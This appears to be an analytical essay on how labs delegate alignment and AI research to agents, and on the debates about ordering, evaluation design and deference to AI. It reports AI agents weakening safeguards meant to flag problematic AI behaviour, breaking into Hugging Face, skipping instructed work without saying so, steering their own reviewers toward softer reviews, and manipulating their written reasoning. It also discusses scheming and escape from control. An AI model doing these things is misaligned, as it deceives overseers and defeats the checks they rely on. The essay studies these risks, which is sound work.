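Agents write a lot of code and do little high-level planning, which is roughly what would happen if developers delegated low-stakes work first. It would also happen if they delegated the most convenient work first, since code is easier to specify and test. The two explanations differ only for work that is convenient to delegate and dangerous to get wrong. The table lists OpenAI's findings alongside rough judgements of how easily people can check each kind of work and what a mistake could do.

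| Work | What OpenAI reports | Ease of checking | Harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical help | Notable increase | Easy: the experiment runs or fails | Usually a few lost hours |
| Research and infrastructure code | Largest category in January, larger since | Fairly easy with good tests | Small in a trial, large in a safety monitor |
| Monitoring training runs | Notable increase, 79% success | Alarms yes, silence no | A fault may remain in the model |
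| Code for serving models | 25% success | Fairly easy with good tests | Can affect every user |
| High-level planning | Minimal fraction of output | Very hard | Months or years of wasted work |

Technical help and planning fit both explanations. Monitoring training runs is harder to explain by checkability because, as in auditing, people can easily check an alarm but not a report that nothing is wrong. A high success rate is only partly reassuring. If 79 percent of runs are healthy, an agent that always reports "no problem" could be right that often without catching any faults. OpenAI's agents may do much better, but developers would need to know what share of real problems the agents catch.

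People can test serving code fairly well, but agents usually fail to complete it alone, which is the reverse of monitoring. For now, these failures keep engineers involved in work that can affect every user. This protection depends on agents' lack of ability rather than a decision about stakes, so it will weaken as agents improve unless developers replace it with a rule.

Infrastructure code is the clearest evidence that convenience matters more than stakes in what developers hand over. It ranges from plotting scripts to the systems that monitor other agents, and the dangerous parts can look like routine engineering. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If developers assigned work mainly by stakes, agents would need special permission to change such code.

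OpenAI restricts agents when it considers the stakes high, mostly by limiting which models can run where. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it moved research into more secure environments. In August, it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted that model further. Over the next week, Astra-class models' share of computing in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59 percent. Researchers shifted much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

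Those restrictions reduced the most dangerous model's access but didn't take any kind of task away from agents in general. This is a sensible way to prevent break-ins, but it does much less to prevent an unintentional mistake in an evaluation, which a less capable model in a secure environment can also make.

Researchers have strong reasons to delegate whatever agents do well. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing, or 40 percent of its staff. These figures don't show why anyone handed over a particular task, so some researchers may well consider stakes. Still, convenience and agents' ability seem to explain more of the pattern than stakes do.

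### Decisions that people keep

OpenAI gives the most specific list of decisions it reserves for people: setting research priorities, judging which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or release a system. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report. Google is less specific. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that people will keep oversight of the process, which could mean anything from approving each experiment to reviewing a monthly summary.

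These commitments concern who has the authority to decide, but agents can still influence the decision. OpenAI's list requires people to judge which results to pursue. A researcher who chooses from an agent's shortlist meets that requirement but may never see the results the agent left out. To find out how much judgement researchers still exercise, a developer could record how often they reject an agent's recommendation and how often they look at the options it omitted.

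The list may also change. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions and need less human input. OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision, but the September report does not specify which decisions now reserved for people would remain so.

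## Where developers and outside researchers disagree about the order

Nearly everyone in this debate expects agents to take over code and routine experiments first, and judgements about strategy and safety last. People disagree about whether starting early makes the later steps safer, where some of the work in between belongs in the order, and whether AI should do the last steps at all.

### Do automated experiments free people's time?

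Wen and colleagues at Anthropic give a practical reason for handing over experiments that have a score. Alignment has more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, so time spent on well-specified problems leaves less for vaguer, riskier ideas, which need human judgement more. They also want agents to answer questions that would take people a lot of work, such as how well a method would perform with a given amount of computing. Agents also record every failed attempt, which published papers usually don't, so later researchers could avoid repeating them.

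Their choice of problem adds a longer-term reason. They expect a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help people train models on work that has no score, so success on a measurable task could carry over to fuzzy ones.

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, worry that convincing but mistaken work will accumulate faster than people can judge it. Greenblatt has seen signs of this in his own use of AI. In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, he writes that models seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where results are hard to check.

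Which effect is larger depends partly on how many results people ask for. Suppose a researcher runs five experiments a week at five hours each, which leaves 15 hours of a 40-hour week for harder questions. If agents run those five experiments and she spends half an hour judging each result, she has 37.5 hours for the harder questions. If the agents run 50 experiments instead, judging them takes 25 hours and she is back to 15. If judging each of those 50 results takes an hour, she can't finish in a 40-hour week.

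Africa, whose forecast draws on evidence from inside the same institute as Bowkis and colleagues, thinks the bottleneck in most of the research agendas he considers is a lack of precise questions, which running more experiments does not supply. He expects AI to help people find these questions as a brainstorming partner, perhaps doubling their productivity, but not to replace their judgement about which question captures the real concern. He therefore wants the field to stop paying for people who mainly carry out experiments and invest in people who can choose directions. Wen and colleagues want to use the time they save for something close to this work of choosing directions.

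A developer could test both claims with records it probably already has. If researchers spent more hours on open-ended questions after they began delegating, and a blind recheck found no more errors in accepted results than before, Bowkis and colleagues would have less reason to worry. If checking used up the time saved, or the error rate rose, Wen and colleagues would have to revise their case. No developer seems to have published either the hours or the error rate.

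### Does empirical work make the rest safer to automate?

Carlsmith wants developers to automate empirical alignment research first, partly because people can check it fairly well and partly because it could help them check everything else. His argument depends on distinguishing two ways to evaluate research. People can examine the output, for instance by looking for gaps in a paper's reasoning, or the process that produced it, including how developers trained the AI and how it behaves on other tasks. Examining the process may give people good grounds to trust research even when they can't follow its reasoning.

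Checks on the output are weakest for conceptual research, but many questions about how to improve those checks, and how to judge the process behind the output, are empirical. Agents could test whether a model that is honest on problems with known answers stays honest on problems without them. They could also measure how much AI assistance improves people's judgement of work beyond their own ability, or how often interpretability tools detect a planted motive. Each result would help people decide whether to trust an AI's conceptual work.

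Carlsmith does not assume that AI assistance will enable people to judge alignment research well. He finds it hard to imagine that such assistance could make average workers on a crowdsourcing site good judges of new string theory research. People judging alignment research for a superintelligence might be in a similar position.

Critics replied in the comments on his essay that empirical science already depends on conceptual judgement. One gave an example from neuroscience, where published measurements of how long certain signalling chemicals take to be reabsorbed after release gave two answers, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, and a researcher who trusted only data might conclude that biology is messy and move on. According to the critic, the first experiment had measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between two nerve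 cells, and the researchers had assumed, without noticing, that this was the same as reabsorption.

An alignment experiment can fail in the same way, for example if a test of honesty measures politeness instead. Agents could repeat the test a thousand times and become more certain of a score that doesn't measure honesty.

Carlsmith agrees that normal science needs this kind of thinking, but his categories concern how people evaluate an idea once they have it. After somebody suggests that the two experiments measured different things, another experiment can test that. The critic answered that this helps only when the AI makes the suggestion. A person can usually check a missing idea that an AI reviewer names, but has nothing to check when the reviewer reports that nothing is missing. Auditors face the same problem when they find no hidden fault.

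In reply, Carlsmith asked why this should be harder in alignment than in other fields. Companies also want AI to suggest new model designs, and they can't tell which designs it failed to suggest. As long as the AI isn't deliberately withholding ideas, he expects commercial pressure to solve much of the problem for every science.

This is a good reply to the claim that alignment is a special case, but it is less reassuring about timing. A company that misses a better model design loses some efficiency and can find the design later. Another critic pointed out that capabilities research can ultimately be judged by revenue, while alignment research can be judged only by humans. Carlsmith accepts that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, and he thinks restraint on capabilities is extremely important even if alignment research can be automated too.

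Both sides could learn from testing whether agents that get better at running experiments also get better at questioning them. Researchers could plant one false assumption in each of 100 new studies and ask successive generations of agents to find it. The studies would have to be new because an agent might remember the flaws in published ones. If agents got better at finding the assumptions as they got better at scored experiments, Carlsmith's order would look sound. If their experiments improved but they still missed the assumptions, developers would need a separate way to train conceptual judgement before relying on the empirical results.

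### Where does evaluation design belong?

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, replaces the usual division between empirical and conceptual research with three categories. Cotton-Barratt thinks they differ in what automating them requires, what it would achieve and how much damage a subtly misaligned agent could do.

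| Type | Aim | Examples | Main difficulty in automating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Learn how alignment-relevant factors are related | Testing which training method raises a benchmark score | Needs a good measure from somewhere else |
| Conceptual research | Understand what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it | Choosing a metric, defining a kind of misalignment | Little reliable feedback on what counts as progress |
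| Direct alignment work | Make a particular system more aligned | Auditing its training data, supervising its training | Hard to know whether the system is aligned enough to help |

He compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering. By these definitions, the agents in Anthropic's August study did empirical research when they searched for methods on small models, and moved towards direct work when they tried to improve an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8.

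The most contentious choice is to classify the design of benchmarks and evaluations as conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that researchers now do this work alongside their experiments and that it is often the hardest part, but he can easily imagine agents automating the rest of empirical research while people still design the benchmarks and evaluations. Bowkis and colleagues include evaluation design in the empirical work that agents would take on early.

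Wen and colleagues are closer to Cotton-Barratt than you might expect from their enthusiasm for automation. They say the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, and that researchers need metrics that agents can optimise without overfitting. Anthropic's practice is more mixed, because tools such as Bloom already write scenarios and grade replies once a person describes the behaviour to test.

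Africa's categories could help settle much of this disagreement because they separate designing a test from defining what it should measure. People can sample and check the scenarios an agent writes, so the dispute is mostly about whether an agent should define the behaviour being measured, since that definition sets the target for everyone who later uses the score.

Where evaluation design belongs in the order also affects what people should work on now. Cotton-Barratt sees little reason to speed up the automation of empirical alignment research, because that research needs nearly the same abilities as capabilities research and will be automated along with it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt similarly said that AI research and development is fairly easy to verify and that companies are trying hard to make their models good at it. Cotton-Barratt would rather put effort into what the agents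 will lack, above all better measures.

He also warns that developers might be better at reasoning about how to train an aligned model than at measuring whether they have one. Suppose researchers who think carefully about two training methods pick the better one 70 percent of the time, while the best available benchmark scores the better one higher only 60 percent of the time. A developer that always followed the benchmark would then choose the worse method more often than one that followed its researchers, even though its benchmark scores would look better.

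Cotton-Barratt nevertheless wants to automate conceptual research if possible, for instance by collecting training data and building benchmarks for it. He calls this "somewhat fraught", since the same ability could help people develop dangerous technologies. He accepts the risk because good conceptual researchers could work out how to automate the other two types and how far to trust the result. Automating only those two might keep systems safe for a while, but each new generation could defeat methods that nobody fully understood.

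A developer could test whether to hand evaluation design to agents by giving agents and human experts the same one-sentence concern and having each group build an evaluation without seeing the other's. After release, the developer could compare how well the two evaluations predicted the faults that users found. Cotton-Barratt would have less reason to keep evaluation design separate if the agents' evaluations predicted faults as well as the experts' did across several models. If the agents' evaluations mostly measured something related to the concern rather than the concern itself, developers should stop treating defining a test as routine work.

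### When can people rely on work they cannot check?

At some point, people may want AI to do research that they have no good way of evaluating. In his essay for Redwood Research on deferring to AIs, Greenblatt considers the extreme case, in which AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handle outside threats and make the strategic decisions. He sets several conditions:

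- The AIs must not be scheming.
- They must pursue people's interests faithfully on huge, open-ended tasks, including tasks unlike any that people could check in training.
- They must be good at messy conceptual work, at anticipating safety problems and at making decisions with little feedback.
- Some group of people must still be able to correct them.

The AIs would not have to be perfect at the start. Greenblatt hopes for what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs are aligned and wise enough to make the next generation more so. Outside it, each generation might pass on its faults or add to them. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach.

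He would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker AIs are less likely to be schemers and are easier for people to oversee. They would still work quickly, since AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people.

Greenblatt also considers how much extra work safe deference would take. He compares the effort needed to keep AIs trustworthy at a given capability level with the effort needed to reach that level, and calls the ratio a tax. If a lab needs six months to reach the next level and the tax is 50 percent, it needs three more months to do so safely. A lab only one month ahead of a reckless competitor would have to slow the competitor down, find a method that takes less work or take the risk. Greenblatt guesses that, after a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing with about a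 month's lead. The estimate depends heavily on the good start, and he says people probably won't know how much time the AIs need.

His own evidence suggests that the models of early 2026 did not meet the second condition. The April post for Redwood Research draws mainly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it immediately said it had not. The parts it skipped tended to be more difficult and harder to check with a program.

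Having another copy of the AI review the work helped only partly. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. Some write-ups persuaded reviewers that the agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. When agents cheated, they got less done but their work looked better, so a good review could be a poor sign of progress.

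These are the observations of one researcher, who says he often pushes models to their limits on unusual tasks. He blames poor incentives in training and doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work. A commenter in the forum discussion of the Redwood Research post agrees that current AIs are very unlikely to be scheming. A model can satisfy the first condition and still be unfit for work that nobody can check.

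Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is more optimistic about early human-level AI researchers. It concedes that developers probably won't understand alignment well enough to predict whether a given attempt to align a model will succeed. It proposes that they build about half a dozen fairly independent ways of catching a misaligned model, such as interpretability audits, red-teaming and monitoring after release. When one of these finds a problem, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again.

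The plan's main weakness is that repeated attempts select for misaligned models that the checks miss. How much this matters depends on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose the checks together miss 1 percent of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, the first model to pass has about a 1 percent chance of being misaligned. If only 5 percent do, the chance is about 16 percent. The developer would also need about 17 attempts on average at the 5 percent rate, compared with two at the 50 percent rate, so a long run of failures is a reason to distrust a model that finally passes. Anthropic's essay also treats repeated failure as a reason to change plans.

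Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September 2026 that developers can rely less and less on one of the checks, reading a model's written reasoning. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate that reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without producing any.

Greenblatt made forecasts that will soon be testable. He gave a 70 percent chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced by April 2027 on work like his, and a 45 percent chance that it would be virtually gone. He thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. If reviewers who knew the right answers found that it had disappeared on those tasks too, he would have reason to defer to AI sooner. If it persisted in models that had passed all of Anthropic's checks, Anthropic would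 have to explain why checks aimed at dangerous misalignment are enough to justify trusting the models' research.

### Should anyone delegate alignment research at all?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, rejects the plan to hand alignment research to AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would already be too dangerous to trust with it. They say a weaker AI might be safe to use but could not contribute the insight that people lack. They want an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

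Other critics say that some people have settled on having AI solve alignment without ever trying hard to understand the problem, and so would not recognise a wrong solution. One researcher who favours automation replied that people should work on alignment directly now, partly to be better prepared to automate it later.

Carlsmith's main answer to the critics is that human researchers may be too slow. In the scenarios that worry him most, AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on a small number of people. Suppose making the next generation of AI safe takes 2,000 researcher-years, so 500 people would need four years. If automated capabilities research produces that generation in one year, safety research needs either four times as much labour or three more years.

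Supporters of automation emphasise the labour that AIs could add to alignment research, while MIRI emphasises the years the research needs. Carlsmith wants both, but doubts that governments and companies will agree to a long pause. He also thinks it unwise to rely on a little human work being enough, on AI progress being slow, or on researchers learning to run copies of human minds on computers. Research by AIs could help even if it doesn't solve alignment, because it might produce evidence of danger that persuades people to stop.

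Much of the dispute is about which ability AI acquires first. Carlsmith expects that AIs able to escape human control would also be able to do expert alignment research, so someone would probably have had useful AI researchers before humans lost control. A critic suggested that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities might seize power without being much good at alignment. Carlsmith conceded that such a range of capability could exist, though he doesn't consider it the most likely case.

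The events of 2026 give the critics some support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when the best evidence of AI skill in alignment research came from problems with a score. But hacking a company is far easier than escaping all human control. MIRI's side would be most likely to shift if a closely controlled AI made a conceptual advance in alignment that MIRI's own researchers accepted as correct and important. Carlsmith's side should lose confidence if models learned to evade every available monitor before producing such an advance.

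### Company staff, outsiders and their interests

Some of the strongest warnings come from inside the companies. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with aligned models. According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and wants outside auditors and governments to enforce the safety frameworks that companies now adopt by choice.

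Pachocki also wrote that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against AI. Kahn calls this circular. The two positions would be compatible if developers used existing models to build the defences while they slowed down, but Pachocki's argument is for smarter ones.

Anthropic gives similar reasons for not waiting until researchers understand alignment properly: competition is strong, regulation is weak, and advanced AI could bring immense benefits, including for safety research. Anthropic describes the competition fairly, but its own models are part of it, and the company would lose business by slowing down alone.

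Outside researchers are just as divided. Cotton-Barratt wants to speed up the automation of conceptual research, which most orderings put near the end. Greenblatt would prefer that developers gain more time, but if they can't, he thinks deferring fully to AIs that are only just capable enough is probably the best strategy left. When an Anthropic employee argued that alignment is difficult, an outside researcher replied that it is on track to be solved because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure.

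Carlsmith published his case for automation in April 2025, when he was a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He later joined Anthropic, an AI developer. In a comment about the move, he acknowledged that employees with shares in an AI company can lose money when it puts safety first, and that this can bias their judgement about safety. He planned to accept shares for now, partly so that he could donate some of the money, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job. The shares are a reason to look closely at any later change in his views, though they cannot explain the argument he had already published.

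Researchers outside the companies have professional interests too. Africa describes strategic judgement as his team's core function, suspects AI will automate it last, and recommends spending more on people who are good at it. His forecast may well be right, but he has a stake in it. More independent evidence would come from a blind comparison in which his team and current models judged the same research proposals, followed by small trials of the ones they chose.
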